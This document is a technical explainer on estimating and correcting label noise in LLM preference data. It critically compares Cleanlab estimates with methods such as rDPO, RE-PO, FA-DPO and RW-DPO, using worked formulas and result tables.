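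Suppose 500 responses are labelled "good" and both thresholds are 0.6. The classifier gives 240 of them a probability of at least 0.6 of being good, and 60 a probability of at least 0.6 of being bad. The other 200 reach neither threshold. Scaling up the 240 and 60 so that they total 500 gives 400 and 100, so the estimated error rate among responses labelled "good" is 20%.

The separate thresholds compensate for a classifier that is more confident about one class than another. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds label errors exactly under certain conditions, even when the predicted probabilities are partly wrong. But *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the errors the method found did not match those that people recognised.

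### Single responses instead of pairs

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Cleanlab on five datasets to show how common noise is before introducing a training method, SelectiveRM. Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 HH samples.

That is about twice the number of comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. Pan and colleagues also define a sample as one prompt with one response. They name Cleanlab in their appendix but don't explain how they prepared the HH data. The most likely explanation for the doubled count is that they split each pair in two, labelling the chosen response good and the rejected one bad.

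If so, a flagged sample isn't necessarily a mistake. When a crowdworker compares two excellent recipes, one of them has to be rejected. Once the pair is split, the rejected recipe is an excellent response labeled "bad", and a good classifier will flag it even though the comparison was right. "Chosen" and "rejected" describe how a response compares with the other one in its pair, so a single response has no true label of this kind for confident learning to recover.

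The effect can be large. Suppose that every comparison is correct, and that a classifier sees one response at a time and accurately predicts its chance of having been chosen. If the predictions are spread evenly between $0.5-w$ and $0.5+w$, both thresholds are $0.5+\tfrac{2}{3}w^2$, and confident learning estimates an error rate of

$$\frac{1-w-\tfrac{2}{3}w^2}{2}.$$

| Range of predicted probabilities | Estimated error rate when no comparison is wrong |
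|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 17% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 39% |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 47% |

The harder it is to tell from a single response whether it won, the closer the estimate gets to 50%. Counting flagged samples without the rescaling in step 5 would give somewhat lower figures, such as 34% in the middle row. Cleanlab's result for HH could arise even if no comparisons were reversed. Some of the flagged samples are surely real mistakes, but the total doesn't show how many. A reversed comparison makes both of its single-response labels wrong, so it would help to know how often Cleanlab flagged both responses in a pair.

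The results for the other datasets fit this explanation:

| Dataset | Samples flagged | Probable source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.44% | Severity of harm in one response |
| HelpSteer | 3.58% | Helpfulness score of one response |
| UltraFeedback | 6.09% | Overall score of one response |
| HH | 38.97% | Comparison of two responses |
| SHP | 47.77% | Comparison of two Reddit comments |

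For their training experiments, Pan and colleagues used a cutoff to turn the scores in the first three datasets into two classes. If they did the same for Cleanlab, each label describes a single response, and a classifier can predict it without seeing a competing response. The two datasets with very high figures are the two that contain only comparisons. SHP's figure of 47.77% is close to what a classifier would produce if it could hardly tell winning comments from losing ones.

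The low figures are not reliable as flip rates either. The 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF probably refers to severity labels, so it would be weak evidence about noise in the preference pairs that a developer would use for DPO. Cleanlab would also not flag labels with a consistent bias, because they are easy to predict. Pan and colleagues nevertheless cite the low figures as evidence that three of the datasets are clean enough to use as ground truth in their experiments.

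Pan and colleagues also argue that noise in preference data varies from one example to the next, and they criticise other methods for assuming that it depends only on the class. Confident learning makes this assumption.

### Choosing a rate on noisy test labels

Chowdhury and colleagues didn't know the true noise rate of the HH data, so they trained GPT-2 Large using rDPO with assumed rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and measured how often each model ranked a test pair the same way as the crowdworker. A rate of 0.1 worked best. They used the same rate for cDPO, then repeated the comparison of methods with Llama-2-7B. The table shows how much each method improved the win rate over the SFT model.

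| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.20% | 45.78% |
| cDPO, $\hat\varepsilon=0.1$ | 18.34% | 39.16% |
| rDPO, $\hat\varepsilon=0.1$ | 24.32% | 51.20% |

These figures are improvements in win rate, not win rates. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which a language model judge preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's chosen one. If the improvements are relative, rDPO's win rate with Llama-2-7B was 1.512/1.458, or 1.04, times DPO's, a gap of less than four percentage points. If they are in percentage points, the gap is 5.4. The paper gives no margins of error, and the comparison may be unfair to cDPO, which was run with a value chosen for rDPO.

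The test labels contain mistakes too, but random flips don't prevent them from ranking the settings correctly. If a model ranks a share $a$ of pairs as slip-free annotators would, its measured accuracy is

$$\tilde a = (1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\,(1-a) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a.$$

This rises with $a$ as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. With 20% flips, models with true accuracies of 80% and 75% would score 68% and 65%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from five points to three, so the developer needs nearly three times as many test pairs to detect it.

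Measured accuracy doesn't determine the flip rate, however. A score of 68% fits a true accuracy of 80% with 20% flips, 72.5% with 10% flips, or 68% with none. The best setting doesn't identify the flip rate either. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, rDPO ranks the responses correctly at any assumed rate below one half, so all four settings would have the same accuracy. Any differences in practice come from limited data and the details of training. Since 0.1 was also the lowest value in the search, a lower one might have worked better.

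Using the ordinary DPO loss on held-out labels wouldn't solve the problem. With enough data, that loss is lowest for a model that predicts the recorded labels, including flipped ones, so it would favour an assumed rate of zero even if many labels were flipped.

Held-out accuracy can at least rule out high flip rates. Under the random-flip model, no method can predict more than a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the recorded labels on average, because the flips are unpredictable. Yeh and colleagues' DPO model, trained on the original HH data, matched 72% of the test labels. The flip rate can therefore be at most about 28%, which excludes 0.3 and 0.4, two of the four values in Chowdhury and colleagues' search. Cleanlab's 39% can't be the flip rate either. After cleaning the data, Yeh and colleagues reached 83%, but they measured this on cleaned test labels, so it doesn't lower the bound for the original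 data.

All of this assumes that the flips are random. If crowdworkers share a bias, a model that learns it from the training labels also scores higher on test labels with the same bias. This may have happened in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the standard reward model scored higher on the original validation labels than models trained with corrected or smoothed labels. On labels from GPT-4, its accuracy fluctuated and the alternatives did better overall. GPT-4 has its own biases, but the result is a reason not to choose a setting only by its score on the original labels.

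### Adding noise to noisy data

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets and measured how much of their best accuracy the reward models kept.

| Dataset | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
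| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |

HH lost the most for three of the four models. The exception, Llama-2-7B-chat, had already been trained on part of the HH data, so the measure depends on the model's history as well as on the labels. The percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If the best accuracy on HH were 70%, keeping 78.9% of it would mean about 55%, five points above chance.

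As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities also moved towards 0.5 sooner for HH and LMSYS than for the other datasets. They suggest that the HH labels may have been noisier to begin with, but they don't estimate a noise rate.

Close calls would look the same as labeling errors, because reversing 30% of labels moves a recorded 70:30 split to 58:42 whether the original split came from mistakes or honest disagreement. Shen and colleagues also found that paired responses are more alike in HH than in UltraFeedback, which makes close calls more likely in HH. LMSYS further weakens the link between falling confidence and noise, since its accuracy was among the least affected by the added flips.

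### Which estimates are comparable

Four of the figures are close to 25% or 39%, but similar numbers here don't always measure the same thing.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 37% | Labels that differ from a researcher's choice |
| Wang and colleagues | About 25% | Labels that differ from the average of ten models trained on them |
| Yeh and colleagues | 25.8% | Labels that differ from most of eight outside models |
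| Converted from Bai and colleagues | 25% | Wrong labels, if each pair has a correct answer and both groups err independently and equally often |
| Derived from Yeh and colleagues | 10–16% | Flips, if unanimous models show what careful people would choose |
| Pan and colleagues | 39% | Probably single-response labels that a classifier finds implausible |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 0.1 | The best of four settings for one method |

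The first three estimates are all disagreement rates, but the researchers compared the labels with something different for each. The two committees' figures match the converted 25% only by coincidence, because the conversion corrects for the researchers' mistakes, while the committee figures aren't corrected for the committees' mistakes. If the outside models' majority vote were wrong on 10% of pairs, independently of the crowdworkers, the 25.8% disagreement rate would correspond to a crowdworker error rate of about 20%.

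The similarity between Cleanlab's 38.97% and the 39% of harmlessness labels that most outside models rejected is also a coincidence. Cleanlab's figure covers the whole dataset and probably treats each response separately, while the 39% covers only harmlessness and is based on comparing the two responses in each pair.

Only the range of 10% to 16% is an estimate of the flip rate, which rDPO needs. Its lower end matches the setting that Chowdhury and colleagues chose, but this is weak support for either number. The range relies on a few dozen relabelled pairs, and they chose 10% because it trained the most accurate model of those four settings, which could also have happened if the true flip rate were different.

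## Methods that estimate the noise during training

Published noise estimates for one dataset can range from 7% to 39%, so a developer may prefer a method that estimates the noise from the labels while the model trains. RE-PO (Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization) estimates each annotator's reliability, while FA-DPO (Flipping-Aware DPO) estimates a flip probability for each pair. Several other methods look for suspect labels without estimating a rate. The developer must still choose a setting for all of these methods, and in some cases that setting is effectively a noise rate.

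### One reliability per annotator

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how often each of several observers misclassifies the same cases when nobody knows the right answers. Their algorithm estimates the true class of each case, scores the observers against those estimates, and then revises the estimates by giving more weight to observers with better scores. It repeats these steps until the estimates stabilize. Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013, applies the idea to comparisons by scoring the items with a Bradley–Terry model while also estimating each annotator's reliability.

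Dawid and Skene assume that each case has one true class, so their model counts an honest minority vote as an error. Crowd-BT allows for pairs so close that honest annotators can disagree. So does *RE-PO*, which uses a language model in place of Crowd-BT's list of item scores.

Let $\eta_k$ be the reliability of annotator $k$, and let $p=\sigma(m)$ be the model's probability for the response that the annotator chose. RE-PO assumes that the annotator makes this choice with probability

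$$\eta_k\,p + (1-\eta_k)(1-p).$$

With only one annotator, this is the random-flip model with $\varepsilon = 1-\eta$. Training alternates between two steps. The first computes a confidence $w$ for each label, the probability that the label is correct given the model's current prediction and the annotator's current reliability:

$$w = \frac{\eta_k\,p}{\eta_k\,p+(1-\eta_k)(1-p)}.$$

The second step uses these confidences to update the model and the reliabilities. The model trains on the loss $-w\log\sigma(m)-(1-w)\log\sigma(-m)$, and $\eta_k$ becomes the average confidence of annotator $k$'s labels. Alternating between steps in this way is called expectation–maximization. In practice, RE-PO works on small batches and moves $\eta_k$ only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the batch average, with $\alpha=0.1$ in the main experiments.

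Suppose an annotator with a current reliability of 0.9 has four labels in a batch:

| Model's probability for the recorded label | Confidence $w$ | DPO's push | RE-PO's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.27 |

The average confidence is 0.79, so the reliability falls from 0.90 to $0.9\times0.90+0.1\times0.79=0.889$. The label that strongly conflicts with the model's prediction has lost most of its influence.

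RE-PO's push on a label is $w-p$, and $w$ is larger than $p$ whenever the reliability is above one half. A suspect label therefore still pushes the model towards the recorded response, but only weakly. With a reliability of 0.9 and a margin of −5, the push is 0.05, compared with 0.99 under DPO. The formulas don't support the paper's claim that a confidence near zero "flips the optimization direction toward the true preference". Any correction has to come from other, similar pairs.

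The difference $w-p$ also equals the push of Copas's loss with an assumed noise rate of $1-\eta$. So with a single annotator, RE-PO is Copas's loss with an assumed noise rate that changes during training.

### Why one label per pair is not enough

The main theorem in *RE-PO* is that repeated updates bring the estimate $\eta_k$ to the annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that already predicts the true preference probabilities, which must not all be one half. The conference abstract limits the claim to this ideal case.

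The estimate goes wrong unless the model's predictions are right, and the developer hopes to have such a model at the end of training. In the running example, 90% of careful annotators prefer one response and 20% of labels are flipped, so 74% of the recorded labels favour that response. The table shows the value $\eta$ moves to from a starting value of 0.9 if the model's prediction stays fixed.

| Model's prediction | $\eta$ after one full update | $\eta$ after many updates | Implied flip rate |
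|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (the true preference) | 0.86 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.74 (the recorded share) | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0% |

The final values in all three rows fit the labels equally well, because each row's values give a 74% chance that a label favours the better response. More pairs of this kind, with one label each, would not help to choose between the rows.

During real training the model's predictions change too. Suppose $\eta$ starts at 0.9 and the model is flexible enough to fit the labels. The best-fitting prediction is then 0.80, which makes the average confidence exactly 0.90, so the update leaves $\eta$ unchanged. The same happens for any starting value from 0.74 to 1. In practice the model and $\eta$ change at the same time, and the final estimate depends on the starting value and on how fast each changes.

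Separating flips from close preferences requires an extra assumption, usually that some pairs are so clear that careful annotators would all agree. With a flip rate of 20%, about 20% of the labels on those pairs are wrong, whereas without flips hardly any are. But when each pair has only one label, a model can recognise the clear pairs only by generalising from similar ones. A simple reward function makes this possible because it isn't flexible enough to fit the noise. A large language model can fit the same labels with a flip rate of zero by keeping every margin below 1.39, which corresponds to an 80:20 split.

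Collecting several labels on each pair would at least put an upper bound on the flip rate. If 95% of labels agree on the clearest pairs, the flip rate can't be above 5%.

Knowing who gave each label helps compare annotators' reliability. Suppose Ana's reliability is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.7. Label flips multiply the recorded preference by $2\eta-1$, where $\eta$ is the annotator's reliability, so the factor is 0.8 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben. But reliabilities of 1.0 and 0.75 fit the labels just as well if careful people's preferences are closer to an even split than the first pair of reliabilities implies. The labels therefore show that Ana's factor is twice Ben's, but not how often either of them makes a mistake.

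### What RE-PO gained

The team trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark in which a language model acts as judge and compares answers with reference answers. The scores below are length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the judge's bias toward long answers. Hölder-DPO is another robust loss, discussed below.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
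|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| rDPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Hölder-DPO | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

RE-PO also raised the win rates of other losses by 1.3 to 4.7 points. These were IPO and two DPO variants, SimPO and CPO, that don't use a reference model. Label smoothing beat RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of loss and model. The paper's description of the experiments doesn't give the flip rate used for rDPO, so the comparison with rDPO may reflect a poor choice of rate.

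These datasets contain no annotator identities, so the team treated all labels as coming from one "virtual annotator", which reduces RE-PO to a single noise rate for the whole dataset. The labels came from reward models. A reward model scores a given pair the same way every time, so its errors are systematic rather than random, and the reliability that RE-PO estimates here isn't one minus a human flip rate.

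The starting reliability affected the results, although according to the theorem it shouldn't. The scores below are for Mistral-7B. With plain DPO, that model had a length-controlled win rate of 28.5% and a raw win rate of 28.6%. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users.

| Starting reliability | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
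| 0.99 | 30.9% | 31.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.90 | 35.5% | 33.0% | 14.7% |
| 0.75 | 31.1% | 33.3% | 12.4% |
| 0.55 | 31.4% | 32.0% | 11.8% |

With a starting value of 0.9, RE-PO gained 7.0 points over DPO on the length-controlled measure. With the other three starting values, it gained 2.4 to 2.9 points. The raw win rate was much less sensitive to the starting value. A developer who has to choose this value still has to guess a noise rate, and 0.9 amounts to a guess of 10%. The final version of the paper gives no Arena-Hard score for plain DPO, so it doesn't show whether RE-PO improves on DPO on that benchmark.

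The update speed made a similar difference. Values of $\alpha$ other than 0.1 gave length-controlled win rates between 30.1% and 33.4%. At the slowest speed, 0.001, the estimate changes so little that the method is close to Copas's loss with a fixed rate of 0.1. The win rate at this speed was 30.9%, still above DPO's, so part of the gain may come from the shape of the loss rather than from estimating the noise.

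The seven-point gain is probably also too optimistic because the team compared eight combinations of starting value and update speed on AlpacaEval 2, then used the best one for the main results on the same benchmark. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so some of the advantage of 0.9 could be due to chance.

### The test against GPT-4o's labels

To check whether RE-PO recovers a known reliability, the team treated GPT-4o's labels as correct for pairs based on UltraFeedback. They reversed a growing share of the labels and trained a model with half a billion parameters. In a second test, they gave each of two simulated annotators a copy of the data and added errors to only one copy. In both tests, the estimates closely followed the true reliabilities. In the second, the estimate for the unaltered copy stayed steady while the estimate for the other fell.

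This is good evidence that RE-PO can detect added random flips. The experiment doesn't test whether RE-PO can tell flips from close preferences, because only the number of flips changed. Testing that would mean making the preferences closer without adding flips, for example by drawing each label from a 70:30 split instead of a 90:10 one. If the estimated reliability fell, RE-PO would be treating close preferences as flips.

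The "true" reliability here is also the share of labels that match GPT-4o's choice. A mismatch on a close call lowers this share, so it is closer to one minus the error rate than to one minus the flip rate. The second test was easier than most real cases because both annotators labelled the same pairs.

### Real annotators

The team also trained on MultiPref, where the training data come from 227 identified annotators, so RE-PO could estimate each annotator's reliability. The length-controlled win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as a second judge, the gains were 2.7 and 4.1 points.

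The estimated reliabilities again depended on their starting values. The team tried starting values from 0.80 to 0.99, and higher ones brought the estimates for most annotators closer to 1. A group with clearly lower reliability appeared every time. As the example of Ana and Ben predicts, a developer can tell from the data which annotators are less reliable than others, but the overall level of the estimates depends partly on the starting value the developer chooses.

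Low reliability on MultiPref may reflect an annotator's taste rather than carelessness. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement on its pairs to taste. An annotator may always prefer the shorter answer without making mistakes. If most others prefer the longer one, the model learns the majority's preference and assigns this annotator's labels low confidence. RE-PO then gives a consistent minority less influence on the trained model, which some developers may not want.

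Individual confidences can still be used to find labels worth checking. One prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 to classify a text about a film. Both responses began with the correct number and a short explanation, but the preferred one continued with a long series of unrelated problems. RE-PO's confidence in the label was 0.037. At a reliability of 0.9, the model must assign a probability above 99% to the label being wrong to produce a confidence that low.

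### A flip probability for each pair

RE-PO assumes that an annotator is equally likely to slip on every pair. Under pair-dependent noise this isn't true, because annotators may, for example, make more mistakes on long responses. FA-DPO, which Xu and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, gives every pair its own flip probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p+\varepsilon_x(1-p)\big], \qquad \varepsilon_x = \sigma(\omega\cdot h(x)+\omega_0).$$

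The first formula is Copas's loss with a separate rate for each pair. The second is a logistic regression that predicts the rate from features $h(x)$, with weights $\omega$ and $\omega_0$ learned during training. The features are the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is to the model, and their implicit rewards. Each is included as an average over the two responses and as their absolute difference.

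The push towards the recorded label is DPO's push, $1-p$, multiplied by a factor that depends on the flip probability:

$$(1-p)\cdot\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p+\varepsilon_x}.$$

The table gives its value at a margin of 0.5, where the model mildly favours the recorded label, and at −0.5, where it mildly favours the opposite label.

| Predicted flip probability | Model favours the label | Model contradicts the label |
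|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | −0.25 |

When the flip probability is below 0.5, training still moves the model toward the response labeled as preferred, but less strongly as the probability rises. At 0.5 the label carries no information and has no effect. Above 0.5, training moves the model toward the other response, because a label that is wrong more often than right is evidence for that response. cDPO can also move the model against the label, but only once the margin exceeds its limit, whereas FA-DPO can do so from the start of training.

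The reversal is useful only if the flip model is right. The loss also has a wrong solution that fits the labels equally well, in which every preference is the opposite of the true one and every $\varepsilon_x$ becomes $1-\varepsilon_x$. Xu and colleagues therefore begin with a period of ordinary DPO, which treats the labels as correct, before they fit the flip model. On the version of the dialogue data with easily distinguished responses and 20% of labels reversed, the trained model ranked 97% to 99% of clean test pairs correctly with the initial DPO period and 77% to 85% without it.

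### What the flip model needs

Two theorems support FA-DPO. The first shows that its loss leads to the same solution as training on clean labels if the flip probabilities are correct. The second shows that gradient descent finds the correct flip model if the predicted preferences already match the true ones. Each theorem assumes the other's conclusion, so they don't show that the two estimates will improve each other when both start out inaccurate.

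The second theorem also requires features that vary independently of each other, and its proof requires every preference to differ from 50:50 by some minimum amount. Pairs split 50:50 don't help estimate the flip model, because reversing their labels leaves the split at 50:50.

More basically, the features must predict labeling mistakes without also predicting honest preferences. Suppose people enjoy elaborate language in short answers but find it tiresome in long ones. A flip model based on length could fit the second preference as a high rate of mistakes on long answers and then reverse those labels. With only one label per pair, researchers couldn't detect this error from the labels.

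The features also don't include which response the annotator chose. They can represent a higher error rate on pairs with very unequal lengths, but not a tendency to choose the longer response by mistake. An annotator who chooses the longer response without reading mislabels only the pairs in which the shorter response is better. FA-DPO would give those pairs the same flip probability as pairs in which the longer response is better, provided their other features were the same.

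### FA-DPO against cDPO and rDPO

The table shows win rates over the SFT model. "Dialogue" is the version with easily distinguished responses.

| Model and dataset | Labels reversed | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, dialogue | 20% | 62.30% | 53.55% | 82.85% |
| Pythia-1B, dialogue | 40% | 49.05% | 54.10% | 78.60% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 66.05% | 54.85% | 66.90% |
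| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 67.05% | 57.80% | 69.80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 64.50% | 59.75% | 65.10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 56.10% | 55.90% | 68.50% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 47.75% | 44.75% | 61.35% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 34.60% | 36.65% | 59.00% |

FA-DPO scored highest in every comparison, though by less than a point in two of them. Xu and colleagues don't state the flip rates they gave cDPO and rDPO. Even the true average rate would have fit these data poorly, since both methods assume that every pair is equally likely to be flipped.

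With Llama-3.1-8B, FA-DPO ranked 78.8% of clean test pairs correctly when 20% of labels were reversed and 78.9% when 40% were. If the flips were random, a 40% rate would require about nine times as many pairs as a 20% rate for the same precision, so accuracy would be very unlikely to stay the same. FA-DPO's flip model must therefore have identified most of the reversed labels.

The simulation made the reversed labels easy to identify. The team chose which labels to reverse using a logistic model with the same form and kinds of features as FA-DPO's. They reversed every pair whose flip probability reached 0.8 and no others, so the flips were deterministic once the model was set up. To make the test less favourable, they let FA-DPO use only the length features. Its predicted flip probabilities still closely matched the actual pattern, so length must have carried much of the information.

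The results therefore show that FA-DPO can recover a pattern of errors that its features describe. Real errors may follow other features or none, and the paper doesn't include a test with purely random flips. On the original UltraFeedback labels, where nobody knows which labels are wrong, FA-DPO ranked 73.1% of test pairs correctly with Pythia-1B, compared with 68.2% for DPO. The win rates were almost the same, at 66.9% for FA-DPO and 67.0% for DPO.

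### Downweighting or dropping suspect labels

Other methods don't ask for a flip rate. Hölder-DPO, from Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne's *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025), changes the loss so that extreme contradictions count for little. SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues introduce alongside their Cleanlab figures, trains a reward model on only part of the data. Reliability-Weighted DPO (RW-DPO), from Luo and colleagues, estimates a separate weight for every pair. Each replaces the flip rate with another choice:

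| Method | Treatment of suspect labels | What the developer still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Hölder-DPO | Reduces the push from labels that the model strongly contradicts | An exponent, $\gamma$, that controls how quickly the push falls |
| SelectiveRM | Leaves out the labels that fit worst | The share to keep, $\kappa$ |
| RW-DPO | Reduces the weight of contradicted labels and can reverse them | A cut, $c$, and a saturation weight, $w_{\text{sat}}$ |

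*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) addresses deliberately flipped labels. Its method removes the pairs whose reversal could change training most. Here too, the developer has to choose a value, in this case an upper limit on the number of flips.

In Hölder-DPO, a label's influence on training falls back towards zero when the model strongly contradicts it. Statisticians call this property redescending. Copas's loss shares it, and with both losses a confidently wrong model learns little from a correct label. In the RE-PO comparison, Hölder-DPO's length-controlled win rate was 1.6 points above DPO's with Mistral-7B and 1.5 points below it with Llama-3-8B.

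SelectiveRM compares each recorded label with the reward model's predictions for responses of similar meaning. It gives each match between a label and a prediction a penalty, which is high if the texts are dissimilar or the scores differ. It then matches a share $\kappa$ of the labels with the lowest total penalty and trains only on those. A label that conflicts with the predictions for all similar responses has a high penalty for every match, so it tends to be excluded.

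Leaving out labels accounted for just under half of SelectiveRM's improvement over ordinary training on PKU-SafeRLHF with added label flips. Mean squared error was 0.089 with ordinary training, 0.072 when SelectiveRM had to match every label, and 0.057 when it could leave some out. The best $\kappa$ was close to one minus the noise rate, so a developer still needs an estimate of the noise rate to choose $\kappa$. At $\kappa=0.8$, the method leaves out a fifth of the data even if every label is correct. Setting $\kappa$ from the Cleanlab figure for HH would leave out 39% of the data.

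The method also can't distinguish a flipped label from an honest minority vote, since both conflict with the model's predictions for similar responses. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones. A bias that many annotators share would break this assumption.

### How much one label can reveal

Even perfect knowledge of the preferences wouldn't be enough to find every flip. Suppose the flip rate is 20% and a label names the less popular response. On a 90:10 pair, the probability that the label is a flip is

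$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}=0.69.$$

If 20% of votes are flipped at random, a recorded vote for the less preferred response has a 0.69 probability of being a flip when annotators' true preferences split 90:10, but only 0.27 when they split 60:40. Even on the 90:10 pairs, a method that dropped every such vote would lose about three correctly recorded votes for every seven flips it removed.

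Luo and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. If a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, the best possible test is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the true reward difference. To find all the flips among $n$ pairs, the smallest $|d|$ has to be slightly larger than $\log n$. For 20,000 pairs that is about 10, so at least 99.995% of careful annotators would have to agree on every pair, which is not true of any real preference dataset.

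RW-DPO is therefore designed to identify only the clearest cases. It starts with an ordinary DPO model and divides each margin by a measure of how widely the margins vary. Each label starts with a weight of 1 and keeps it unless the model contradicts the label by more than $c$ of these units. Beyond $c$, the weight falls as the contradiction grows, and the method reverses the label if the weight reaches $w_{\text{sat}}$ over repeated updates. With the language model settings, $c=0.85$ and $w_{\text{sat}}=0.005$, a label that the model contradicts by two units gets a weight of 0.66 in the first update, equivalent to a flip probability of 34% in Copas's loss. No weight falls below one half with these settings, so the method never reverses a label.

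In the linear simulations described earlier, RW-DPO's main advantage over the other corrections was a low cost when there was nothing to correct. With no flips its error was 0.178, only slightly above DPO's 0.162, while Copas's loss and rDPO had much larger errors. When there were flips, it was barely better than Copas's loss:

| Average over flip rates from 10% to 40% | DPO | rDPO | Copas's loss | RW-DPO |
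|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, random flips | 0.632 | 0.406 | 0.385 | 0.381 |
| Error, flips that depend on a feature | 0.666 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.526 |
| Angle, flips that depend on a feature | 0.591 | 0.592 | 0.571 | 0.566 |

The last row shows the error that changes how the model ranks responses. DPO learns a wrong preference from feature-dependent flips, and a method that starts from DPO's predictions starts with the same wrong preference. RW-DPO removed only about 4% of this error. Luo and colleagues' guarantee requires the initial model to point in the right direction, and they acknowledge that feature-dependent flips can violate this condition.

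RW-DPO was much more precise when the researchers reversed labels only on clear-cut pairs, flagging 95% of the reversed labels and less than 1% of the correct ones. The researchers tuned every method on clean validation data, so a developer without such data might choose a worse cutoff.

### Better results without finding the errors

Reversed labels were much harder to find in the language-model experiment. RW-DPO flagged 30% to 31% of them and 11% to 13% of the correct labels, so at least half of its flags fell on correct labels. Its win rate was still high. The table compares RW-DPO with PLC-DPO, a 2026 method from Cho and colleagues that mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label. A win rate of 50% means that a method did as well as DPO trained on the original labels. The last two columns show how much of each method's total correction went to labels that the team had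 reversed.

| Labels reversed | RW-DPO, win rate | PLC-DPO, win rate | RW-DPO, correction on reversed labels | PLC-DPO, correction on reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 53.8% | – | – |
| 10% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 26% | 10% |
| 20% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 43% | 20% |
| 30% | 55.1% | 54.0% | 51% | 30% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both did better with 30% of labels reversed than DPO did with none, and neither did worse as more labels were reversed. Their average win rates with reversed labels were almost equal, at 54.1% for RW-DPO and 54.0% for PLC-DPO, although PLC-DPO spread its correction evenly over reversed and correct labels, apparently without distinguishing them. Luo and colleagues present RW-DPO's more selective correction as an advantage, but these win rates show little benefit from it.

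Targeting the labels that are wrong therefore doesn't explain why these methods did so well. Both also beat DPO when the team reversed no labels, and both ranked clean test pairs slightly less accurately than before. The more likely cause is a change in how far or in what way training moves the model, as with rDPO in the same experiment. A developer who saw only the win rates could easily conclude that the method had found the errors in the dataset.
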